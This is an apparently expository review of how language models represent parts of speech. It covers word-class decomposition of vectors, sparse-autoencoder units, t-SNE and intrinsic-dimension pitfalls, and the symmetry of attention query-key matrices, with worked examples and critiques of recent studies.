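- **Random labels.** Each word keeps its random label throughout, as in Hewitt and Liang's method. Shuffling the labels of individual occurrences is a weaker control, because it also prevents memorising and so makes almost any real score look good.
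- **Words used as both noun and verb.** *Walk* is the same token in *a long walk* and *they walk*, so its identity gives no clue to its class. In a decoder, the clue has to come from the preceding words.

### Word, class and interaction

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words used as both nouns and verbs. They searched six collections of English text with grammatical labels, about 706,000 words in total, and found 78 word forms that appear at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb. They ran the sentences through six decoders, three from the Pythia family and three trained on the much smaller amount of text available to a child. At each layer, they averaged each word's residual vectors separately for its noun uses and its verb uses.

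They then split each average into four parts:

average for word *i* in class *c* = overall mean + word part + class part + interaction

The word part is what *walk* shares across its noun and verb uses. The class part is what all the words share when used as nouns, or when used as verbs. The interaction is the remainder, such as something specific to *walk* as a verb.

To illustrate the calculation with a single entry, suppose it averages 9 for *walk* as a noun, 3 for *walk* as a verb, 3 for *run* as a noun and 1 for *run* as a verb.

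- Overall mean: 16 / 4 = 4.
- Word part for *walk*: its mean is 6, which is 2 above the overall mean.
- Class part for nouns: their mean is also 6, so this part is 2 as well.
- Interaction for *walk* as a noun: the other parts predict 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the real value is 9, which leaves 1.

The squares of the word part, class part and interaction are 4, 4 and 1 in each of the four cells, so their shares are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. Houghton and colleagues apply the same calculation to whole vectors, using squared lengths. They estimate each part from two separate halves of the data and count only what the halves have in common, so that chance differences between sentences don't inflate the shares. In simulations with an interaction share of 0.100, their estimate was 0.101.

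The published shares leave out context, which the averaging removes. Houghton and colleagues give separate figures for single occurrences, where context is the largest part. These are the ranges across the six models at the last layer:

| Part | Share of the averages | Share of a single occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.66–0.85 | 19–36% |
| Class | 0.05–0.10 | 1.5–3% |
| Interaction | 0.10–0.25 | 3–8% |
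| Context | left out | 56–72% |

The paper's main text gives the class share as 0.039 to 0.078, but its detailed results show that this range is for a different comparison, between nouns used as subjects and as objects. The word, class and interaction shares must add up to one, and in Pythia 410M the word and interaction shares leave nearly 0.10 for class.

Part of speech therefore accounts for a small share of the vector, and most of its effect is specific to the word. When *walk* changes from a noun to a verb, its vector moves partly in a direction shared by all 78 words and partly in a direction specific to *walk*. Part of speech may account for a different share in words such as *bread*, which are nearly always nouns. The method can't test those words because it needs both noun and verb uses to separate the word from its class.

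Houghton and colleagues tested whether the interaction simply reflects the different words that come before nouns and verbs. Predicting it from the residual vector of the preceding word accounted for only 11% to 21% of the interaction at the last layer. They also trained small networks on an artificial language in which word and class had purely additive effects. Networks with a nonlinear step often developed an interaction anyway, but its typical share was only about 0.006 in the widest networks, compared with 0.10 to 0.25 in the language models.

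The direction that separates nouns from verbs contained less than 1% of the part of the vectors that identifies individual words, so word identity is nearly perpendicular to what words of the same class share. Removing that direction would remove almost nothing of what distinguishes *walk* from *run*.

In a final experiment, Houghton and colleagues removed this direction and then trained a separate linear classifier for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. Average accuracy was 90% in the largest child-scale model and 94% in Pythia 1.4B. With shuffled labels, it was about 50%.

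These classifiers can't have relied on word identity. But each one learned from other uses of the same word, so it could have used typical preceding words, such as *the* before nouns and *to* before verbs. The result shows that the model represents the noun and verb uses of *walk* differently, but not that the noun and verb uses of *run* differ in the same way. To test for a common category, a researcher could keep the shared direction, train one classifier on 77 of the words and test it on the remaining word.

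### The angle between two words of one class

Suppose class accounts for 5% of the variation between centred word vectors, the low end of the range for averaged vectors. If each vector has length 1, a noun's vector is √0.05 times the class direction plus a remainder with a squared length of 0.95. A verb has −√0.05 in place of √0.05. If the remainders of different words are independent, their dot product averages zero, which leaves only the class part:

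- Two nouns: √0.05 × √0.05 = 0.05, an angle of 87.1 degrees.
- A noun and a verb: −0.05, an angle of 92.9 degrees.

With a class share of 10%, the top of the range, two nouns would have an expected cosine of 0.10 and an angle of 84 degrees. For single occurrences, where the class share is 1.5% to 3%, the angle would be 88 to 89 degrees.

Individual pairs vary much more than this. If the remainders were spread evenly over 100 directions, the cosine of a single pair would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and roughly three in ten pairs of nouns would have a negative cosine. The cosine between *bread* and *car* would therefore be very weak evidence of whether both are nouns. The cosine would be higher for nouns with related meanings, such as *bread* and *toast*, because their remainders aren't independent, but this has little to do with their being nouns.

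The difference is easy to find across many words. With 100 nouns and 100 verbs, the mean cosines within and between classes would differ by 0.10, give or take less than 0.01. To test the gap, a researcher should shuffle the labels of whole words and recalculate it many times, because each word appears in 199 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent.

A linear classifier would separate nouns from verbs far better than the angle does on the same vectors. Along the class direction, nouns average 0.22 and verbs −0.22, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a classifier given this direction would be right about 99% of the time. It could ignore the other 99 directions, which all contribute to the cosine. A real classifier would have to learn the direction from examples, so it would be somewhat less accurate.

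Without centring, a baseline cosine of 0.99 would shrink the gap of 0.10 to 0.001.

### Parts of speech in a sparse autoencoder

A single class direction is a simplification, since the study of *walk* and similar words also found a sizeable interaction. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for smaller components using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a large set of units, only a few of which are active for each vector. Researchers hope that each unit will correspond to one recognisable feature, such as being a determiner.

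Bondielli and colleagues applied an existing autoencoder with 131,072 units to vectors from layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B, using text labeled with 17 parts of speech. For each part of speech, they trained a linear classifier on the units and ranked the units by how strongly they indicated that class. They then kept the fewest top-ranked units such that at least one was active on 95% of the class's tokens.

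This left 498 units, 12% of which belonged to more than one class. A classifier that used only these units was right 87% of the time in cross-validation. When the researchers replaced all 498 with randomly chosen units, accuracy fell to 24%.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder units | 88% |
| Layer-30 residual vectors | 92% |
| Embedding vectors | 88% |
| Units, with random labels for each word | 54% |

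Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 34-point gap between real and random labels that word identity plays a minor role. But a classifier that uses embedding vectors did as well as the units, even though it has to give a token the same label in every sentence. Most of the accuracy could therefore come from each word's usual part of speech. Testing on words that never appeared in training would show how much of the accuracy carries over.

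The groups of units also overlap heavily. For each class, Bondielli and colleagues calculated how often its tokens activated each of the 17 groups, then divided the rate for the class's own group by the sum of all 17 rates. The result would be 1 if the tokens activated only their own group, and 0.06 if they activated all the groups equally often. The average was 0.27. A class's own group was active on about 95% of its tokens, so a typical token activated three or four groups.

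Some of the overlap occurs because the same word can be a verb or a noun. Verb units were also active on nouns in pairs such as *to drink* and *the drink*. Other units responded to position. When the researchers put "1." in front of a sentence that began with *I*, units that had been active on *I* became active on the number instead.

Determiners, conjunctions and other classes with few members tended to form compact groups and have high scores. Bondielli and colleagues caution that this may have little to do with grammar, since a few units are enough to detect a class with few word forms.

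### Maps of word vectors

Many papers illustrate clusters with a two-dimensional map, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. These methods keep near neighbours in the original space close together on the map, but the distances between groups are much less reliable. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) repeats earlier advice not to read the distance between two groups on such a map as their distance in the original space.

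The groups in a t-SNE map can also be misleading. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same number to every squared distance between data points leaves the possible t-SNE maps unchanged. They used this to build a weakly clustered copy of a real biological dataset, and its maps were almost indistinguishable from the original's.

In the 5% example, the expected squared distance between vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × 0.05 = 1.9 for two nouns and 2.1 for a noun and a verb. If every pair had exactly these values, subtracting 1.9 would give squared distances of 0 and 0.2, as if all the nouns were at one point and all the verbs at another. Those two points would have the maximum silhouette score of 1, while the original vectors would score about 0.05 with straight-line distance. Because t-SNE can draw the same map for both, a map with separate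 groups of nouns and verbs can come from vectors with angles of about 87 degrees within a class and 93 degrees between classes.

A map can also hide groups that exist. Bergam and colleagues generated two clusters in a high-dimensional space, and t-SNE displayed them correctly. When they added one point at the centre of the data, the two clusters no longer appeared on the map. In other tests, t-SNE placed points that were far from all the rest inside a cluster.

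Running the projection method several times is a useful but insufficient check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that on some datasets the clusters change from run to run, while on others the map stays extremely stable even though its pattern comes from noise. The study explores changing the data points slightly before each run to expose such patterns. Calculating a silhouette score from the original vectors and comparing it with scores for shuffled labels avoids the map altogether.

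## Following grammatical groups from layer to layer

To find the layer at which nouns and prepositions separate in a model, and whether they merge again later, a researcher must repeat the measurement at every layer on the same occurrences of the same words. Published layer-by-layer curves rise in some studies and fall in others, partly because some models were given the words as input and others had to predict them, and partly because some grammatical classes contain thousands of different words and others a few dozen.

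### One measurement at every layer

The gap between same-class and different-class cosines is easy to track, but its raw size is hard to compare between layers because the spread of cosines also changes. Suppose the gap for nouns and prepositions is 0.10 at layer 2, where random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.20, and 0.04 at layer 20, where the standard deviation is 0.04. The gap has shrunk by more than half but doubled relative to the spread. Plotting the raw gap and the gap divided by the standard deviation, along with a curve for shuffled labels, helps distinguish a change in the classes from a change in the whole layer.

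Curves for encoders and decoders also have to be interpreted differently. In *the fresh bread*, only an encoder can add information about *bread* to the vector at *the*. In a decoder's late layers, vectors shift towards predicting the next word, so the vectors for two nouns may move apart only because a verb follows one and a full stop follows the other.

### Masked and visible words in BERT

BERT learns by predicting masked words. Mamou and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, used this to compare its vectors for masked and visible words. For masked words, they replaced a word with a mask token, took the vector at that position and labelled it with the hidden word's class. For visible words, they left the text intact and took the word's own vector.

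They collected 50 random occurrences for each of the 33 most frequent part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank, a collection of labelled English text. At each layer they measured the groups of vectors in several ways:

- **Capacity** is the number of groups a linear classifier can separate per dimension. Each group gets a random plus or minus label, and the researchers look for the number of dimensions at which a classifier can separate plus from minus for half of all such labellings. If 33 groups need 330 dimensions, the capacity is 0.1.
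- **Radius** is the size of a group relative to the length of its average vector.
- **Dimension** is the number of directions over which a group spreads, counting the vectors that matter for drawing the boundary.

Groups with a small radius, a low dimension and unrelated centres are easier to separate, so they have a higher capacity.

For masked words, capacity rose from layer to layer while radius and dimension fell. For visible words, all three trends were reversed. The difference makes sense because a masked noun and a masked verb start with the same embedding vector, so only context can separate them. A visible *the* starts with its own vector and is easiest to tell from *of* at the beginning, before context spreads out the occurrences of each word. Related models, including RoBERTa and the first GPT, had similar trends.

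Among visible words, classes with few members, such as determiners, grew in radius and dimension and lost capacity, while large classes hardly changed. This may have more to do with the number of different words in each class than with grammar. Fifty determiners are mostly copies of *the* and *a*, so their vectors start at a few points and almost have to spread out, whereas fifty nouns are mostly different words, and their vectors are spread out from the start. Mamou and colleagues found that, across all the tags, the change in capacity was correlated with the number of different words in the group.

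The better evidence for grammar comes from words that occur with at least three part-of-speech tags. For these words, the capacity of the part-of-speech groups rose across BERT's layers and peaked in the middle ones, even though the words were visible. Word identity can't explain the rise, because the same word belongs to several groups.

In the same study, with the same kind of vectors, a linear classifier became more accurate in deeper layers when trained on 80% of the visible words but less accurate when trained on only 10%. Mamou and colleagues suggest that the noun and verb uses of each word move apart while the classes as a whole become more tangled. A classifier with many examples can learn the small differences between a word's noun and verb uses, so rising accuracy doesn't mean that nouns as a group are moving away from verbs.

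A decoder has to infer the next word from context, just as a masked language model has to infer the masked word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) traced predictions through the layers and sorted them by the class of the word the model finally predicted. Determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks became the top prediction at earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the final one if the final one was a function word or punctuation mark. Frequency may explain some of this lead, since an early layer that favours common tokens such as *the* will often match the final prediction by default.

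### Dimension and neighbours in four newer models

Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, followed visible words through two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa-large, and two decoders, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The words came from 539 English documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words each and belonged to eight classes: nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, determiners, pronouns and prepositions.

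Their main measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which vectors can vary independently around a given point. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even though it sits in a three-dimensional room. To estimate it, they count a vector's neighbours within some distance, then within a fixed fraction τ of that distance:

d = log(neighbours within the smaller distance / neighbours within the larger) / log τ

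On a flat sheet, halving the distance leaves a quarter of the neighbours, which gives d = 2. If halving the distance reduces the number of neighbours from 64 to 4, d is 4. The neighbours of a determiner can belong to any class, so the average over determiners describes the region where determiners lie, not the shape of the determiner group alone.

A second measure tracks whether a word keeps its neighbours. Suppose the nearest neighbour of one occurrence of *the* at layer 10 of a 1,218-word document is *bread*, which was its 300th nearest neighbour at the first layer. Dividing 300 by half the number of words gives a score of 0.49. Averaged over a class, the score is close to 0 if neighbourhoods stay the same and about 1 if they are unrelated.

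Vallisa and colleagues conclude that function words both expand into more dimensions and collapse earlier than content words, but the peaks they report do not follow this pattern uniformly.

| Model | Where intrinsic dimension is highest |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Function words on a broad plateau in the middle layers, content words later |
| BigBird | All classes at layer 13, after a decline for determiners, pronouns and proper nouns |
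| Gemma-2-2B | Function words, verbs and adverbs at layer 6 and again at 11–13, nouns and adjectives later |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prepositions at layer 4, pronouns, determiners and adverbs at 9, all classes at 15, pronouns and determiners again at 19 |

ModernBERT fits the conclusion well, but in Gemma, verbs and adverbs group with the function words. In Llama, pronouns and determiners peak last, which is hard to describe as an early collapse. In BigBird, determiners and pronouns don't expand early at all.

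Vallisa and colleagues attribute the expansion and collapse to how a model links a function word to the word it introduces, such as *the* to *bread*. In the encoders, function words kept more of their first-layer neighbours than other classes did, but in the decoders they kept the fewest, especially in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that a decoder can make the link only after processing the later word. But a decoder's vector at *the* never receives information from *bread* at any layer, so any changes in that vector must come from earlier words or from the model's prediction of the next one.

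Changes in dimension often correlated with changes in neighbourhood, but the study measured neighbourhood change against the last layer in encoders and the first layer in decoders. Both choices are sensible, because encoders mix in context so early that a comparison with the first layer soon stops varying, and a decoder's last layer mostly represents the next word. But because the reference layers differ, the correlations can't be used to compare encoders with decoders.

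To test how well these curves predict a word's class, Vallisa and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10,000 tokens, excluding proper nouns. The classifiers received only each token's intrinsic dimension and neighbourhood change at every layer.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, function or content | Accuracy, seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension and neighbourhood change | 0.878 | 0.529 |
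| Dimension only | 0.850 | 0.486 |
| Neighbourhood change only | 0.830 | 0.424 |
| Shuffled values | 0.593 | 0.171 |

The best classifier for telling function words from content words had an F1 score of 0.830. F1 reflects both the function words a classifier misses and the content words it mislabels as function words. The paper's text gives the F1 as 0.878, but its table lists that figure as the accuracy.

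The shuffled control is a weak baseline. The published precision and recall imply that about 37% of the tokens were function words, so calling every token a content word would be right 63% of the time, more often than the control. The best result combines the curves of all four models, but accuracy with any one model was still about 80% or 81%. That is well above 63%, so the curves differ between function and content words.

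To see what function words gain from context, the researchers also averaged the vectors of the function words in each of 928 medical abstracts and trained a classifier to predict the abstract's specialty, such as cardiology. In both encoders, accuracy with function words was far lower than with content words in the early layers, but it rose steeply around layer 19 and became nearly as high. By then, the vector of a word like *the* contains a good deal of information about the topic of its text. Accuracy was higher at layers where intrinsic dimension was lower. The classifier predicted medical specialties, although the main text describes this correlation as a result about grammatical role. The correlation may also arise simply because both quantities change with depth.

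### How repeated words change the dimension

In 1,200 words of English, *the* may occur 60 times and *toast* once. Many of the nearest neighbours of a *the* vector are then other copies of *the*, while the nearest neighbours of the *toast* vector are all other words. A classifier could therefore separate function words from content words partly by detecting repetition.

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) show that comparisons between parts of speech can depend heavily on which words are sampled. They took 10,000 noun and 10,000 preposition vectors from Qwen3-8B, each at the end of a Wikipedia passage. The sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns but only 43 different prepositions, and the nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension at nearly every layer. When the researchers instead used 25 nouns and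 25 prepositions of matched frequency, with 400 occurrences of each word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

The reversal comes from using neighbourhoods of 128 vectors. In the first comparison, each preposition occurred about 230 times on average, so its 128 nearest neighbours could all be the same word in other contexts. Each noun occurred about four times, so nearly all its neighbours had to be other nouns. The estimate for prepositions therefore measured variation with context, while the estimate for nouns measured the variety of the vocabulary. With 400 occurrences of every word, both estimates measure variation with context.

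Osman and colleagues checked that copies of a word lie together. In early and middle layers, almost all of a word's nearest neighbours were the same word. In the final layers of the most varied sets, the share fell to between 20% and 40%. When the neighbourhood size was close to the number of copies, this late mixing with other words produced a second, sharper peak in dimension that was unrelated to the words themselves. Some of the multiple peaks in Gemma and Llama could have a similar cause.

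*Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry* (Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, 2026) reports that nouns, verbs and other large classes lie in higher-dimensional regions than short function words in BERT and GPT-2. The same caution applies to this result, because a difference in vocabulary size alone can produce it.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension also don't reliably measure what the name suggests. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* proves that a network's layers can't raise the true intrinsic dimension of their input, although estimates routinely rise in early layers. The proof doesn't settle whether this holds for a single position in a text, because each position also takes in information from others. But the paper adds that a finite vocabulary can produce only separate points, whose true dimension is zero at every layer.

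The estimates reflect how evenly a vector's neighbours are spaced. Suppose the two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 2, and a layer moves them to distances 3 and 4. A simple estimator, one divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller, rises from 1.4 to 3.5. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts in the early layers, which is enough to make the estimates rise. The estimates also closely followed a measure of how evenly the vectors' variation was shared among directions. A class that "expands" may therefore only have become more evenly spread.

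### Angles that predict lengths

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, combine angles with lengths. They calculate a token's cosine with every token in the text and fit a straight line that predicts the tokens' lengths from these cosines. The token's strength is R², the share of the variation in length that the line accounts for. They call the token an attracting magnet if tokens at a small angle to it tend to be long, and a repelling magnet if they tend to be short. A repelling magnet's strength is given a minus sign. For example, if three tokens have cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with *the* and lengths of 10, 13 and 16, the line fits perfectly and *the* has a strength of −1.

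Liu and colleagues ran 100 paragraphs of about 200 words each through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. To give the decoders access to later words, they repeated each paragraph and used the second copy. Almost every next word in the second copy is easy to predict, so the curves may differ for ordinary text.

In early layers, the correlation between a token's signed strength and its type (0 for function words, 1 for content words) was as high as 0.8. Function words repelled much more strongly than content words. The correlation declined in deeper layers, where many tokens switched between repelling and attracting, in some models more than once.

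The measure is a correlation within a layer, so it doesn't show that one token shortens or lengthens others, as the magnet picture suggests. The correlation could arise because function words have shorter vectors than content words and tokens have higher cosines with their own class. Suppose all function words have a length of 10 and all content words a length of 20, and cosines are 0.6 within each class and 0.4 between classes. The tokens closest to *the* are then the short ones, so *the* is repelling, and the tokens closest to *bread* are the long ones, so *bread* is attracting. Every function word would be repelling and every content word attracting, without any token affecting another. This can't be the whole explanation, since in the early layers of real models most content words were repelling too, only more weakly.

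Liu and colleagues see nothing in the transformer's design that would encourage such a pattern. In BERT, however, the vectors between layers have already been normalised, so they differ in length only because of the learned rescaling and shift. Those differences depend only on direction, so BERT should show some link between angle and length.

### What zeroing a vector removes

To test whether the magnets matter, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of BERT to label parts of speech and another to classify the sentiment of a text as positive or negative. At an early layer, they set every repelling vector whose R² was above 0.5 to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen vectors.

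| Layer | Tagging, random | Tagging, repelling | Sentiment, random | Sentiment, repelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 6.8% | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 11.3% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| 3 | 85.8% | 42.7% | 89.6% | 81.8% |

The abstract summarises this as a fall in tagging accuracy from 91% to below 10%, but that is true only of layer 1. The starting accuracy may also have been higher than 91%. The paper gives unmodified accuracies of 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, but these look swapped, because tagging accuracy was exactly 94.9% in several of the later tests.

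The random control rules out the objection that removing random vectors would do as much damage, but it doesn't match the kind of token removed. Repelling tokens were mostly function words, while a random choice includes many content words. The method also covers the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which a random choice would seldom include. Zeroing an equal number of function words with weak magnet strengths would be a fairer control.

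When the same number of random vectors were removed, BERT still labelled 74% of tokens correctly, so most tokens were probably not zeroed. The fall to 6.8% must then include errors on many tokens whose own vectors were left in place. Clues to their labels may have been lost, since *the* and *to* help to show whether the next word is a noun or a verb. Zeros may also disrupt the later layers, because such vectors never occurred in training. Neither explanation involves the relation between angles and lengths.

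Liu and colleagues recognise this problem in a third task, question answering, where the answer tokens repelled most strongly in the last layer. They decided against zeroing these tokens because the model can't find an answer that has been removed, so they would learn nothing about magnetism from the result. The same objection applies equally to tagging. A cleaner test would rescale all the vectors at a layer to the same length. Angles could then no longer predict lengths, but each vector would keep its direction and with it most of the information about its word. If the model still tagged words correctly, it would not need magnetism for tagging.

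At layer 1, the contrast between grammar and meaning is also weaker than it looks. Guessing gets about half the sentiment labels right, so the fall in sentiment accuracy from about 91.5% to 61.1% removes almost three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Layer 2 gives better evidence of a contrast, because zeroing the repelling tokens there ruined tagging but affected sentiment little more than the random control did.

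In the last three layers, Liu and colleagues instead zeroed strongly attracting tokens, or magnets. Sentiment accuracy fell to between 70% and 85%, compared with 90% to 92% when they zeroed random tokens, while tagging accuracy barely changed. But at layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy was identical whether they zeroed magnets or random tokens, and apparently equal to the unmodified model's. The most likely reason is that the tagging model had hardly any magnets to zero at those layers, so the result can't show that late magnets are unimportant for grammar.

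### Where the trends can be compared

In these studies, visible function words change a great deal across a model's layers. In BERT their groups spread out while larger classes hardly change, and in ModernBERT and BigBird their vectors come to reflect the topic of the text. Liu and colleagues also found the largest difference between function and content words in the early layers, before context has had much effect. These results fit a simple explanation, that a function word starts from nearly the same vector wherever it occurs and gradually picks up information from its context. The same explanation would apply to a noun that occurs 60 times in a document, so the results are weak evidence about grammar until someone compares classes whose words are repeated equally often.

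The studies are harder to compare on depth because they measure different things. Mamou and colleagues measure the dimension of a single class's spread, while Vallisa and colleagues measure the dimension of each vector's surroundings, which include other classes. The first grew across BERT's layers for function words, and the second rose and fell in newer models, so both results can be true. A class can also spread in more directions without becoming harder to recognise, as long as the new variation doesn't affect the direction that distinguishes it from other classes.

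Classifier results fit this last possibility. Li and Subramani found that linear classifiers recognised inflections about equally well at every layer, while their accuracy on a word's base form declined with depth, from 90% to 30% in the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large. Inflection therefore doesn't emerge at a particular layer when measured with classifiers, although a part of speech can emerge at several layers when measured by intrinsic dimension.

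The middle layers do stand out in another study of decoders. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) predicted the local dimension at the last token's vector in short excerpts from 46 features of the excerpt, such as its share of pronouns and the length of its sentences. In Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Apertus, the features explained 44% to 55% of the variation in local dimension in the middle layers, compared with 25% to 27% in early ones. Removing word frequency from the features made almost no difference. But the features describe whole excerpts, and an excerpt full of pronouns can lie in a high-dimensional region whether or not pronouns themselves do. A proper comparison of layers would need to measure the cosine gap, capacity and intrinsic dimension of the same vectors, with equal numbers of words and occurrences in every grammatical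 class.

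## Testing whether similar words attend to each other

A small angle between the vectors for *bread* and *toast* affects what a model does only if some later step depends on it. Attention is the obvious step to check. Depending on the matrix a head has learned, a small angle can raise the attention score between two tokens, lower it or have no effect.

### From two vectors to an attention score

Suppose a head is calculating how much *toast* should attend to an earlier *bread*. Let x be the normalised residual vector at *toast* and y the one at *bread*. The head multiplies x by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, and y by another learned matrix W_K to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of the two:

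score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y = xᵀ M y

The query-key matrix is M = W_Qᵀ W_K. The head divides each score by √n, where n is the number of entries in a query, and then applies a softmax to turn the scores into attention weights.

If M were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the score would be the dot product x · y. Normalisation makes the vectors about equally long, so ranking tokens by score would be nearly the same as ranking them by cosine. Each token would attend most to itself, then to other copies of the same word, then to similar words.

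No single head in GPT-2 can have this matrix. In the smallest GPT-2, a residual vector has 768 entries but a query or key has only 64, so each head discards most directions. A head comes closest when W_Q equals W_K, which gives the dot product within 64 directions. Two words' vectors can be close in the full space but perpendicular within those 64 directions.

### Bread, cake and bake

Suppose *bread* is (1, 0), *cake* is (0.9, 0.44) and *bake* is (0, 1), and the rows of M are (0, 0) and (4, 0). The score is then four times the second entry of the query word's vector times the first entry of the other word's vector.

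| Query word | Score with *bread* | Score with *cake* | Score with *bake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bake* | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| *bread* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *cake* | 1.76 | 1.58 | 0 |

*Bake* and *bread* are 90 degrees apart, but they have the highest score in the table when *bake* is the query. When *bread* is the query, *cake* (26 degrees away) and *bake* (90 degrees away) both score 0. This head matches one direction in the query word with a different direction in the other word. A trained matrix can match any direction with any other, and a head with 64-entry queries can make up to 64 such matches.

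A word with a score of 0 still gets some attention. If the input to an encoder head is only these three words, and we leave out the division by √n, *bake* gives 59% of its attention to *bread*, 40% to *cake* and 1% to itself. *Bread* has three equal scores, so it gives each word a third. A chart of attention weights would show *bread* giving *cake* 33%, even though *cake* scores no higher than the other two words.

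Word order also matters in a decoder, because the query always comes from the later word. In *they bake bread*, *bread* can attend to *bake* but *bake* can't attend to *bread*, and this head gives the allowed pair a score of 0. To link the two words, the head would need a matrix with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0).

### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Some heads link verbs with their objects. Clark, Khandelwal, Levy and Manning reported in 2019 that several heads in BERT each follow a particular grammatical relation. In one head, direct objects attended mainly to their verbs. This head identified the verb far more often than a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. In the same year, Htut and colleagues also found heads that follow single relations, but no head that recovered the structure of whole sentences much better than simple baselines.

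Verbs and their objects belong to different parts of speech, so similarity is an unlikely explanation for these links, though a possible one, since *bake* and *bread* share a topic. Sentences whose object is not the noun most similar to the verb can separate the two explanations. In *he left the bread and baked the fish*, *bread* is two words before *baked* and *fish* is two words after it. An encoder head should link *baked* with *bread* if it follows similarity and with *fish* if it follows grammar.

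### Symmetric and one-way matching

Later studies examine the matrix itself. Any M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. The symmetric part adds the same amount to a pair's score whichever word is the query, while the antisymmetric part's contribution changes sign when the words swap roles. In the example, the symmetric part adds 2 to the score in both directions. The antisymmetric part contributes 2 when *bake* is the query and −2 when *bread* is, so the totals are 4 and 0.

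Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measure the balance with a symmetry score:

s = (size of symmetric part − size of antisymmetric part) / size of M

Size here means the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for a fully symmetric matrix and −1 for a fully antisymmetric one. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2, which doesn't fit this range.) Large random matrices and the one-way matrix in the example both score about 0, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a head has learned one-way links.

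Saponati and colleagues argue that the training task determines how symmetric M is. Whenever a token with vector y helps to predict a token with vector x, training adds a multiple of xyᵀ to M. An encoder also uses the token with vector x to predict the one with vector y, which adds a multiple of yxᵀ. If the two multiples are similar, their sum is nearly symmetric. A decoder only predicts later tokens from earlier ones, so it has no matching update. The argument is only approximate for encoders, because they predict just 15% to 30% of the tokens in a text. Saponati and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the updates form symmetric pairs.

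| Model | Type | Median symmetry score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 0.49 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-13B | decoder | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 |
| LLaMA2-70B | decoder | 0.02 |
| LLaMA3-8B | decoder | 0.00 |

The older encoders fit the argument, but ModernBERT scores about the same as GPT-2, so the training task can't be the only cause. LLaMA2-70B and LLaMA3-8B may score lower than LLaMA2-13B partly because several of their heads share one key matrix, while each head in LLaMA2-13B has its own. Better evidence comes from Saponati and colleagues, who trained the same 12-layer design as an encoder and as a decoder. The encoder became more symmetric on all three of their text collections.

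They also tried starting encoders with W_K equal to W_Q, so that each head initially compares tokens by their similarity within its own directions. The 12-layer model reached the ordinary model's final loss in 20% fewer passes through the data on Wikipedia and 35% fewer on a large web collection, but no sooner on a small set of online comments. Comparing tokens by similarity seems to be a useful starting point for an encoder. Training made the matrices less symmetric, though they stayed more symmetric than those with a random start.

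A symmetric matrix does not always favour similar words. The symmetric part in the example gives *bread* and *bake* a score of 2, but *bread* with itself a score of 0. It raises the score of words that share the direction (1, 1) and lowers the score of words that share the direction (1, −1).

O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, found that the symmetric part of each of the 9,512 heads in 14 models has n directions in which agreement raises the score and n in which it lowers it. O'Desky proved that this follows from the design of attention for almost any query and key matrices, provided n is at most half the model's dimension. Any head would therefore have about as many lowering directions as the GPT-2 head that Migliarini had studied earlier, where 33 of the 64 strongest directions were of that kind. Migliarini had suggested that these directions explained the head's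 tendency to suppress its own input. Training determines how strong the raising and lowering directions are, and in some heads one kind is much stronger than the other.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compared the matrices of GPT-2's 144 heads with what the heads do. The table gives rank correlations. The "raising share" is the proportion of the matrix's strength in directions where agreement raises the score.

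| What the head attends to | Antisymmetric share | Raising share |
|---|---|---|
| The previous token | 0.47 | −0.63 |
| Earlier copies of the same token | −0.59 | 0.59 |
| The token after an earlier copy | −0.50 | 0.57 |

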